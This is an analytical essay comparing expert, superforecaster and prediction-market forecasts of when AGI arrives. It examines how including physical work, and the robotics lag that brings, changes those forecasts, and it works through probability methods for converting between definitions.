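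LEAP's definition of AGI allows an AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, but the AI must meet that standard in every occupation. An AI that outperformed professionals in every occupation except psychotherapy would meet Scott Alexander's definition, which requires only 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but not LEAP's.

A footnote in the institute's summary words the definition differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This version requires the system to outperform the best professional, not just match a very good one. But it also drops the cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation, so meeting one definition doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Panelists probably answered the longer version, since it is specific enough to vote on. Any who had the footnote's version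 in mind may have given a later date.

### An 80% chance and a year

Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen if it does. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but a slightly earlier year, 2047.

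The 2050 date sets aside the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. ESPAI's 2042 date doesn't set anything aside, because people who think HLMI will never arrive pull the average curve down. A fair comparison needs LEAP's unconditional date. For any year *t* before 2100:

P(AGI by *t*) = 0.8 × P(AGI by *t*, if it arrives before 2100)

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% that experts give for 2050 and the 75% they give for 2065, so linear interpolation gives an unconditional median of 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters' median would be about three years earlier if their curve rises at the same pace.

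This is only approximate, because the product of two group medians can differ from the median of the individual products. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 30%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. Their unconditional chances for 2050 are 28.5%, 40% and 36%, with a median of 36%, while multiplying the medians of 80% and 50% gives 40%. Multiplying medians is exact if the people who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest, which seems plausible, so the error is probably small.

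The same calculation allows a comparison with the ESPAI curves at other probabilities, though only for the 2023 round:

| Probability | HLMI, ESPAI 2023 | AGI, LEAP 2026 | HLMI and FAOL pooled, ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2039 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2057 or 2058 | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2100 | 2103 |

The forecasts differ over the next few decades but nearly agree by the end of the century. In the next few decades, LEAP's dates fall between the HLMI curve and the curve Adamczewski made by pooling the answers about tasks and occupations.

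Another answer from the same wave suggests that panelists took the definition to be very strict. The institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which runs up to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, but their median forecast for AGI by 2039 was about 20%. A mean and a median aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some experts expect AI to transform society before it meets LEAP's definition.

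### Why the narrower definition got the later date

A machine that meets the HLMI definition, doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, could also do nearly everything on LEAP's list. If the two groups agreed about AI and read the questions literally, their forecasts for LEAP's AGI should therefore be earlier than those for HLMI, or only slightly later. The table shows which of the two dates each difference should make later.

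| Difference | HLMI in ESPAI | AGI in LEAP | Which date it pushes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Part of "every task" | Left out | HLMI |
| Coverage | Every task | 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation | HLMI |
| Cost | Below human workers | Up to five times human labor | HLMI |
| Date of survey | December 2024 | April–May 2026, after further progress | HLMI |
| Performance bar | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th percentile of professionals | AGI, probably |
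| Number of systems | As many machines as it takes | One | AGI |
| Availability | Someone could build it | It is on the market | AGI |
| Disruption to science | Respondents assume none | Not mentioned | AGI |
| Judge | None | A majority of panelists | Unclear |

LEAP's question format should also have produced an earlier date, because panelists named years, which tends to make forecasts earlier. The different ways of averaging probably matter little, since they barely changed the 50% dates in Adamczewski's reanalysis of ESPAI.

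So the stricter parts of LEAP's definition would have to outweigh all of this, and their effects don't look large enough. In the 2018 survey of conference attendees, requiring a single system added between zero and eight years. Bringing a system to market might add a year or two. How much the performance bar adds depends on how quickly someone expects AI to improve once it is competent. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, gives even odds that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. For someone with his views, a bar at the 90th percentile adds very little. Even generous estimates for the three add up to only about 14 years. That is less than the 15 or 16 years between the two medians, and the three would also have to offset the differences that push HLMI back.

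That leaves the respondents and how they read the questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. ESPAI invites only people who publish at AI venues. Economists may expect slower progress than people who build AI, but this can't be confirmed from the headline medians, which combine all the experts.

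LEAP's panelists have a record of underestimating AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey wave from late 2025, reports that AI's benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. In the spring 2026 wave, panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

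But this doesn't explain why LEAP's date is later than ESPAI's, because ESPAI's respondents have also underestimated progress. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. The groups that most underestimated progress also don't always give the latest dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores forecasts against 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters did worse than AI experts. But in LEAP, the superforecasters' date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'.

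The wording may matter more. ESPAI's HLMI question refers to "every task", and respondents seem to have pictured typical tasks. LEAP's definition refers to every non-physical occupation, in all sectors, and to professionals who are better than 90% of their colleagues. That is much closer to ESPAI's FAOL question about "all occupations", which had a median year of 2098 in the 2024 round. If LEAP's unconditional date is compared with FAOL, leaving out physical work appears to make human-level AI arrive about 40 years earlier, but if it is compared with HLMI, about 15 years later. The second result makes no sense as an effect of physical work. The first is no better founded, because it comes from the same two groups of people and from definitions that differ in just as many other ways.

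Respondents may also have paid little attention to the details of either definition. Sarma and colleagues ask whether expert surveys reflect real updating or an old habit of putting AGI 15 to 25 years away. ESPAI's respondents put HLMI 18 years away, and LEAP's put AGI 24 years away. The forecast of 74 years for FAOL doesn't fit that habit, so respondents must sometimes notice what a question describes.

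### Metaculus's questions with and without a robot

Metaculus offers a closer comparison, because the same community answers both of its main questions about AGI. Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, wrote the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which involves no robot. Its criteria come from the question's early text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a robot to assemble a model car.

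| Part | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Scores 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Averages 90% on exam questions from many fields |
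| Mathematics or programming | Reaches the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages | Solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer |
| Game or robot | Learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale Ferrari model, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |
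| Unity | One system, which can explain its answers and report on its progress | The same |
| Human comparison | Easy for a typical college graduate | Possible for at least some people |

The two sets of criteria differ in every test, so the robot requirement can't be the only reason for a gap between the forecast dates. A system could meet the harder set first, because one that can build the Ferrari may not be able to learn the video game.

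Metaculus has also changed the criteria. The early text of the easier question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on another forecasting site, preserves a version that requires 75% in every subject of the knowledge test as well as a 90% average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that only the average remained by March 2026, so a system with one weak subject can pass the new version. This change probably affects the forecast much less than the robot requirement does, but the dates forecast before and after it aren't for exactly the same event.

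The table gives the median forecast dates for both questions. The two summer 2025 medians were recorded three weeks apart, while each later pair was recorded on a single day. Longterm Wiki preserved the March 2026 medians, and the later 2026 medians come from Metaculus's own lists of questions.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18 and August 9, 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 | 5 years 2 months |
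| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| March 20, 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 | 4 years 4 months |
| June 20, 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 26, 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The gap between the forecast dates for weakly general AI and general AI narrowed from about five and a half years in 2025 to a little over three by October 2026. Most of the recent narrowing happened after July, as the date for general AI moved almost two years earlier and the date for weakly general AI moved one year earlier. If forecasters thought of robotics as a separate problem that better software hardly affects, the date for general AI should have moved less than the date for weakly general AI. But general AI was further away, so its date had more room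 to move. The remaining time fell by about a third for general AI and by more than half for weakly general AI.

As with ESPAI, the gap depends on the probability. In Metaculus's October 2026 forecasts, it was 18 months at 25%, three years and two months at 50%, and almost seven years at 75%. Forecasters seem to agree that a robot could build the Ferrari soon after AI passes the easier tests, but many see a substantial chance of a long delay.

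The 25% date for weakly general AI was September 23, 2026, a month before the date of the forecast. A past date was possible because the question resolves to when a system's abilities first became public, even if the judgment that it qualifies comes later. The forecast therefore implied at least a 25% chance that such a system already existed, although some forecasters may not have updated their predictions.

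This could distort the comparison with general AI. The median for weakly general AI moved later from July 2025 to July 2026, which may mean that forecasters had become less optimistic about AI, or that AI could do the work but nobody had put one system through an old set of tests. In the second case, the date for the easier question is too late for the ability it describes, and the gap between the two questions understates how much longer forecasters expect the harder abilities to take.

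### How much of the gap is the robot

80,000 Hours considers the general AI question too strict, because it includes robotics, which lags behind, and too lax, because it tests neither long projects nor new scientific insights. Both complaints are right, but the robotics test is also much easier than it sounds. The question requires "general robotic capabilities" but accepts a single demonstration with one kit. Someone else may supply the robot hardware, and there is no limit on cost. A robot that could assemble model cars on a clean table, at any price, might be useless for plumbing, whereas HLMI requires machines that do a plumber's work better and more cheaply than the plumber. The years that forecasters add for assembling the model Ferrari therefore can't be used to estimate the years they would add for physical work in general.

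The two questions still give a rough upper limit on how much later the Ferrari task makes the forecast for general AI. A hypothetical third question could keep all the criteria for general AI except the robot. Its Turing test would be harder than the one for weakly general AI, and its other tests look at least as demanding, so its date should be no earlier than the September 2027 forecast for weakly general AI. The robot could then account for at most the three years and two months between that date and the November 2030 forecast for general AI. This limit fails if the date for weakly general AI is later because its tests are obsolete or there is nobody to run them. The third question could then have a date before September 2027, and the robot could account for a longer delay.

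A forecast of superintelligence on the same site hints that the robot requirement matters. The median Metaculus forecast puts the first superintelligent AI 28 months after the first weakly general one. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. If forecasters expect superintelligence before a robot that can assemble a model car, they must think the robot is a serious obstacle or that recognition will be slow. But medians of such lopsided forecasts don't add up exactly, and the true median for superintelligence could easily be a year or two later, which would reverse the order. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

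The 2022 tournament did not require a robot. All four of its tests take place on a computer, although 80,000 Hours treats its superforecasters as having used the Metaculus definition, which includes a robot. The superforecasters' median year was 2060. Metaculus users now expect AI to pass a similar set of tests, plus a robot test, 30 years earlier. Adding a physical requirement can't make the expected date earlier, so the difference must come from the four years between the forecasts and from the kind of people who answered. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts forecasters who are unusually interested in AI.

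### Forecasts for purely cognitive labor

If the choice of forecasters matters that much, forecasts that all leave out physical work should also vary with who made them. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how 15 forecasts changed between 2023 and April 2026. Most belong to individuals, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*. The common definition is that most purely cognitive labor can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer.

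FutureSearch's chart ends in 2046, four years before the LEAP experts' conditional median and more than a decade before their unconditional one. Both definitions exclude physical work. FutureSearch's definition requires only "most" cognitive labor, which is easier than LEAP's 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation. This explains some of the difference, although FutureSearch's definition is stricter about cost. FutureSearch also included only forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals, and such people are likely to have thought a great deal about AI timelines and to expect AGI fairly soon.

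FutureSearch admits that its definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the 15 forecasts on the chart. Metaculus is among the 15, but neither of its AGI questions fits the definition well. Its question on weakly general AI requires a system to pass four tests but not to do a job, and its question on general AI requires a robot. Alexander's forecast isn't on the chart but fits much better, because his definition, which covers 90% of knowledge-work jobs, is also cognitive. His median is 2034, 16 years before LEAP's, even excluding the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

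The chart is more useful for showing the direction in which people changed their forecasts. From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, including Amodei, Kokotajlo and the Metaculus community, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Todd later judged that even his March 2025 predictions had been too slow. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier.

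Metaculus's general AI question followed a similar path, even though it includes a robot. Its date was later in October 2025 than in August, then earlier by March 2026. The date for weakly general AI, which doesn't include a robot, kept moving later until at least July. If the physical clause determined how forecasts respond to news about AI, the question without a robot should have moved with the forecasts for cognitive labor. The comparison is loose because the dates on the FutureSearch chart are rounded, but it also suggests that the details of the tests and the wait for someone to judge them can matter as much as physical work.

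### What is left for the physical clause

These comparisons rule out very little about how much physical work affects forecasts. Nobody asked LEAP's panelists about a definition that included nursing and plumbing. Such a definition might add 30 years to their date, and the comparison with HLMI would look the same. The comparisons do show that a forecast's date alone doesn't reveal whether its definition includes physical work. Alexander's 2034 and LEAP's 2057 or 2058 are both dates for definitions that exclude it, and the date for HLMI, which includes it, falls between them.

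The Metaculus gap is the better evidence because both forecasts come from one community on the same day. It suggests that forecasters expect simple robotic assembly within a few years of the easier software tests, and that the expected delay has been shrinking. It doesn't show when they expect a robot to be able to find a fault in an old house.

LEAP is well placed to fill this gap. Sarma and colleagues point out that it surveys the same people repeatedly, which lets the institute track how individuals change their minds. LEAP could also ask half of them the spring 2026 question again and ask the other half a version that adds physical occupations and tasks but keeps the same 90th-percentile bar, cost limit and vote. Each person's earlier answer would serve as a baseline, so the survey might detect the effect of the physical requirement even if it shifted forecasts by only a few years.

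## How far physical skill may lag, and how to convert a forecast

Adding physical work to a definition of human-level AI delays the date AI meets it by the length of the physical lag, which is the time between AI meeting the definition limited to non-physical work and meeting the same definition with physical work included. If robots could do a plumber's work on the day AI first matched people at all desk work, there would be no lag and the date wouldn't change. None of the surveys described so far asked people how long they expect the lag to be, so an estimate has to start from what robots can do and how fast they are improving.

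### Moravec's paradox

The main reason to expect physical skill to lag is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec and dating from 1988. As Scientific American summarizes it, things people find easy are hard for machines, while things people find challenging are often easier for computers. The usual explanation is that our ancestors evolved to see and grasp over hundreds of millions of years, but people have done algebra for only a few thousand, so algebra feels harder even though it takes far less computation.

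The paradox describes a pattern in past technology and doesn't imply a lag of any particular length. The magazine gave folding laundry and twisting doorknobs as examples of what most robots couldn't do, but some robots can now fold T-shirts and open doors, at least in demonstrations.

The lag also varies among physical skills. *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), finds that robots are much better at getting around than at handling objects. A robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. Moving around also involves no contact forces, and movement skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably. A definition that added only driving and delivery to desk work would therefore have a much shorter lag than one that added nursing.

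### How fast physical skills improve

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares how fast AI is improving at different kinds of work. It uses the 50% time horizon, which is the time a human professional needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best AI systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling only about every 20 months.

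For driving, METR took the average distance between software disengagements and converted it to time using assumed speeds. If failures occur at a constant rate, averaging one every *k* minutes, the chance of driving for *t* minutes without one is *e*^(−*t*/*k*). The time horizon is the *t* at which that chance is 50%, about 0.69*k*. The data come from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work. METR also thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The 20 months is therefore one company's rate, and other physical skills may improve faster or slower.

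METR also collected scores on 18 tasks from RLBench, a robotics benchmark, but had not yet tested whether longer tasks are harder for AI, so driving is the better physical evidence in the comparison.

Doubling times can be turned into a rough lag. Suppose that when AI has covered all non-physical work, some physical skill still needs a horizon *R* times longer than it has, and that this horizon doubles every *d* months. The lag in months is then:

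*L* = *d* × log₂ *R*

METR's figures for computer use, where an AI operates ordinary programs by clicking and typing, provide a check on the formula. Horizons there were about 50 times shorter than in the intellectual domains but were growing at a similar rate. With a doubling time of four months, the formula gives a lag of 23 months, close to METR's own estimate of about two years. The table applies the formula to two sizes of gap.

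| How far behind the physical skill is | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 1.9 years | 9.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 years | 16.6 years |

A factor of 1,000 isn't extreme, since METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The lag depends more on the speed of improvement than on the size of the gap. Making the gap 20 times larger less than doubles the lag, while slowing progress from software's rate to driving's multiplies the lag by five. All four numbers assume that progress continues at a steady rate and that a time horizon is a sensible measure of the skill. METR notes that its benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of nursing, so nobody knows which column applies to nursing.

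### What robots could do in 2026

There is no equivalent of METR's chart for robots in general, partly because testing them is expensive. As *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out, it takes either large-scale simulation or real machines that someone has to reset between attempts. Rivière and Denain instead reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks and graded how close autonomous robots were to doing each one in February 2026:

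| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a large building, delivering food |
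| Production deployment | Picking items in a warehouse, maneuvering underwater |

Only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks, warehouse picking, had reached production. Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to be transfer, meaning the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. One robot could unlock a door with a key, for example, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock. Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain consider speed a lesser obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day.

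The task closest to an electrician's work is connecting cables inside a PC, which no robot had attempted in full. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability. Those sockets are easy to reach, though, while an electrician first has to find the cable, often inside a wall.

Success rates for robots depend heavily on what counts as success. Roboticist Benjie Holson, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, published 15 household challenges in September 2025 and expected the hardest to take a year or more. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within about three months, but Rivière and Denain add that its robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts on average. Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026) cites Stanford's latest AI Index,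 which found that robots failed at roughly 88% of household tasks. These figures are compatible because a company can complete a challenge by succeeding once on video, while an average over many chores includes ones robots can hardly do.

An AI that is excellent at desk work isn't necessarily good at controlling a robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested language models from Anthropic and its competitors on robot bodies, mostly in simulation. When the models controlled a robot arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model ever got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. The simulator paused while the models decided what to do next. Controlling legged robots in real time would require about 83 decisions a second, but without extended reasoning the models made fewer than one every two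 seconds.

The models did far better when they gave instructions to a separate neural network already trained to move the robot. Adding a language model as supervisor slightly worsened results on tasks this network could do alone, even with the best models. The strongest models did help on some tasks that the network couldn't do alone.

### Forecasts about robots

In 2023, AI experts expected robots to be able to do 39% of household tasks by 2033, according to The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023). The figure is an average over 17 chores. If those experts were right and AI became able to do all non-physical work in 2030, the lag for housework alone would be more than three years, because robots still couldn't do most of it in 2033.

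Such forecasts can change quickly. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. Both figures are lower limits, so they don't give a median year. A home robot could also be useful without doing everything a cleaner or a cook does.

LEAP has run a survey wave on robotics, which the Forecasting Research Institute lists among its recent topics. Forecasts from that wave are especially useful for estimating the lag because they come from the same panel that forecast when non-physical AGI would arrive. But subtracting one date from the other would require robotics questions with the same performance bar, coverage and cost limit as the AGI question, so a date for robots in warehouses or homes wouldn't be enough.

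### The case for a short lag

Many robots already have hardware that is good enough for a task and lack only an AI that can control it well enough. Holson explains that companies commonly train a robot by having a person operate it remotely through the task hundreds of times. If a person can fold laundry by operating a robot this way, its cameras, motors and grippers must be adequate for the job. An AI that controlled the robot as well as that person could take over without new hardware.

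A person can operate a robot remotely from a computer. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes anything a person can do while working remotely, so read literally, it would require an AI to operate existing robots as skillfully as a human does. AI would then meet this "non-physical" definition later, with little further lag before it could do the physical tasks that people can already do by operating robots remotely. This argument doesn't extend to tasks that need a better hand or sense of touch than existing robots have.

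The lag may also be short because AI can do robotics research. Once AI can do all non-physical work, it will by definition be able to write the software, design the parts and analyze the experiments. Berman and colleagues found early signs of this. Several models that were poor at controlling a four-legged robot directly could write a program that kept it balanced. Given four hours and a graphics processor, the strongest models also trained usable controllers. Neither approach got the humanoid off the floor.

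How much automated research shortens the lag depends on how well simulation can replace real experiments. An AI can run thousands of simulated robots at once, but it can't make a real sheet fall onto a bed any faster. Simulation works better for navigation than for handling objects, so automated research may help least with the skills that are furthest behind.

Industry speakers at Davos in January 2026 said the most difficult technical breakthroughs in robotics were behind them, according to the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026). They still thought home robots needed further advances, and cleaners, carers and plumbers do much of their work in homes.

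### The case for a long lag

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable store of data on robot movements, so companies have to collect most of it themselves. Holson estimates that each step toward coping with new situations takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months. Three such steps would take about a thousand times as much data.

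The best reply is that robots no longer start from nothing, because most of the leading systems build on models already trained on large amounts of text, images, video or robot data. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of new data for most of Holson's challenges. It also trained a robot to tidy bedrooms with data from around 104 homes, and in unfamiliar homes the robot did nearly as well as one trained in those homes. The robot often failed on the first try, but 104 homes is a small number. If other chores generalize as well as tidying, a lack of data won't delay robots for decades.

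Reliability could take longer. Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024. This is partly because small failure rates add up over a long job. If a robot does each step correctly 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, which warehouse robots may already achieve, it would finish 98% of the time. Waymo's 15 years is only one example, though, and some mistakes are easier to fix than a car hitting someone. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up again, but electricians and surgeons are closer to the car because their mistakes can do permanent harm.

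Hardware is another obstacle. Holson says touch sensors are far worse than cameras, more delicate and more expensive. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argues that today's humanoid robots won't learn to be truly dexterous, however much companies spend on training them. *Учени*, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's version of an Associated Press report, quotes both Brooks and Cosima du Pasquier, whose company develops touch sensing. Du Pasquier says many serious scientific problems remain.

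Physical Intelligence's results count against the strongest version of this view. Its robots have no force sensors, yet they can turn keys and spread peanut butter, because a camera on the wrist shows how the fingers and the object bend. Holson had thought both tasks would need a sense of force. Brooks's claim is about today's machines, so it could be true and still be weak evidence about robots built in 2035, especially if AI helps design them.

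Manufacturing is the slowest part. JPMorgan expects US production of humanoid robots to reach 300,000 to 400,000 by 2030 and about 1.5 million by 2035 (Laurente-Ticong, *JPMorgan Forecasts 1.5 Million US Humanoid Robots by 2035*). The research firm IDTechEx forecasts shipments of about 1.8 million in 2036 (Malinga, 2026, *Humanoid robots closer to commercial reality*). Either number is about 1% of the US workforce, which has more than 150 million people.

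A shortage of robots doesn't delay HLMI or FAOL, because both are defined by feasibility. Price does matter for both, though it may not be an obstacle for long. IDTechEx expects the average humanoid to cost about $37,000 by 2030, down from $114,700 in 2024, and thinks operating costs in busy factories could fall below $5 an hour. That forecast is for factory robots, and a robot that could replace a nurse might cost far more.

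Under a definition based on adoption, the lag could be decades even if robots became capable quickly. FutureFive New Zealand reports that in a 2025 Forrester survey, 69% of people in charge of automation said they were adopting or planning to adopt humanoid robots. But in a 2026 Capgemini Research Institute study cited by Laurente-Ticong, only 3% of organizations were expanding their use of humanoids across multiple operations or sites.

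For a definition based on feasibility, the evidence fits a lag of a few years if AI can speed up robotics research and if robots' performance under human remote control is a good guide to what the hardware can do. It also fits a lag of 15 years or more if delicate work around people improves as slowly as Tesla's self-driving software has. Nobody can justify a single number yet, so a conversion has to use several possible lags.

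### Adding the lag to a forecast

Let *C* be the year in which AI covers all non-physical work and *L* the physical lag. AI meets the full definition in the year *C* + *L*. If both numbers were certain, the conversion would be simple addition. When they are uncertain, the probability that AI meets the full definition by year *t* is:

P(*C* + *L* ≤ *t*) = Σ P(*C* = *c*) × P(*L* ≤ *t* − *c*, given *C* = *c*)

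For each possible year *c* for non-physical work, the sum uses the probability that the lag ends by year *t*.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of covering non-physical work in 2030, a 40% chance of doing so in 2040 and a 20% chance of not doing so before 2100. The lag is either 3 or 15 years, each equally likely whatever the value of *C*. That makes these outcomes possible:

| Non-physical work covered | Lag | Full definition met | Probability |
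|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 years | 2033 | 20% |
| 2040 | 3 years | 2043 | 20% |
| 2030 | 15 years | 2045 | 20% |
| 2040 | 15 years | 2055 | 20% |
| Not before 2100 | Either | Not before 2100 | 20% |

The probability for non-physical work is 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, so the median is 2040. The probability for the full definition is 20% by 2033, 40% by 2043 and 60% by 2045, so the median is 2045. Including physical work therefore moves the median five years later, although the mean lag is nine years and a five-year lag isn't possible.

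The medians are so close because different futures determine them. The full definition's curve crosses 50% in 2045, when the futures with an early *C* and a long lag arrive, and before those in which *C* is 2040 and the lag is 15 years. Adding the mean lag to the median year would have given 2049, a year in which no new outcome occurs.

Adding the mean lag can work well when the curve is smoother. For example, if the probability in LEAP's forecast for non-physical AGI rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the unconditional median is 2057 or 2058. Adding the same invented lag of 3 or 15 years moves the median to 2066 or 2067, almost exactly nine years later. The shortcut works here because the curve is straight over the whole period that matters. The shortcut becomes unreliable when a forecaster expects AI either very soon or much later, with little chance in between.

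### When the lag depends on the date

The example assumes that the lag is independent of *C*, but there are good reasons to think the two are related. Suppose robots become able to do all physical work in 2045, regardless of progress in the rest of AI. The lag is then 15 years if AI can do all non-physical work in 2030 but only five if that happens in 2040, so a later *C* means a shorter lag.

*C* and the lag could also both be long, if AI progress is slow in general because money or computing power runs short. The table compares four versions of the example, all with the same forecast for non-physical work, which has a median of 2040.

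| Chance of meeting the full definition | Lag independent of *C* | 15 years after 2030, 3 after 2040 | 3 or 15 years after 2030, always 3 after 2040 | 3 years after 2030, 15 after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2033 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| By 2043 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| By 2045 | 60% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| By 2055 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Median year | 2045 | 2045 | 2043 | 2055 |

In the second column, a later *C* always comes with the shorter lag, though the two lags are still equally common overall. The median stays at 2045, but the forecast becomes much narrower. The 20% chance by 2033 disappears, and if AI meets the full definition this century, it does so in either 2043 or 2045.

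The third column keeps both lags possible after 2030 but assumes that ten more years of robotics would rule out the long one. The median falls to 2043, three years after the median for non-physical work. In the last column, slow progress affects both physical and non-physical work, and the same two lags put the median at 2055, 15 years after the one for non-physical work. If a forecaster reports only a date for non-physical work and an average lag, readers can't tell whether the median should be 2043 or 2055.

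### Joining two conditions

Some forecasters find it easier to give separate probabilities for non-physical and physical work than to estimate a lag. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that AI can do non-physical work by 2040 and a 50% chance that robots can do all physical work by then. The full definition requires both, so it is met on the later of the two dates.

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. AI covers non-physical work in 60 of them and physical work in 50. Those numbers add up to 110, so at least 10 futures must include both. At most 50 can, because physical work succeeds in only 50. For any two probabilities *a* and *b*, the same reasoning gives:

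max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

The joint probability in the example is therefore between 10% and 50%. If the two conditions are independent, it is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

The two probabilities are probably not independent, so multiplying them would give too low a figure. Better AI would help with both kinds of work, and AI that could do all non-physical work could do much of the research needed for better robots. The probability of both is therefore between 30% and 50%. A forecaster can narrow that range by estimating how likely robots are to handle all physical work by 2040 if AI can do all non-physical work by then. An estimate of 70% would give 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

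The bounds also limit the median year for the full definition. It can't be earlier than the later of the two separate medians, or later than the year in which the two probabilities add up to 150%, because the joint probability is then at least 50%. If both probabilities in the example reached 75% in 2055, the median would be between 2040 and 2055. This range is wide, but it requires no assumption about how the two kinds of progress are related.

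### When conversion fails

The formula works only if *C* and *L* refer to the same AI, judged by the same standard. Someone who takes *C* from LEAP, which requires AI to beat the 90th percentile of professionals, needs the lag until robots beat the 90th percentile of plumbers and nurses. The lag until a robot is useful around the house is probably shorter. Cost limits, coverage and the choice between feasibility and adoption also have to match.

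Even with matching definitions, *C* and *L* shouldn't come from different people. Superforecasters might give a late *C* because they expect all AI progress to be slow, while roboticists might give a short *L* because they expect AI to transform their field soon. Adding the two would produce a forecast that neither group believes. Subtracting one group's date from another's can produce an even more obvious error. For example, ESPAI's date for HLMI minus LEAP's date for non-physical AGI gives an impossible lag of about minus 15 years.

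Subtracting one median from the other doesn't give the lag, even when the same people made both forecasts under matching definitions. In the worked example, subtracting gives 5 years, but the lag is either 3 or 15 years. The gap of just over 3 years between the forecasts for Metaculus's two AGI questions has the same problem, and the two questions also use different tests.

Forecasters can also easily count some physical work twice. If *C* already requires AI to do a research chemist's bench work or to operate robots remotely, part of the lag has passed by the time AI meets the non-physical definition. Adding a lag estimated from today's robots would then make the forecast for the full definition too late.

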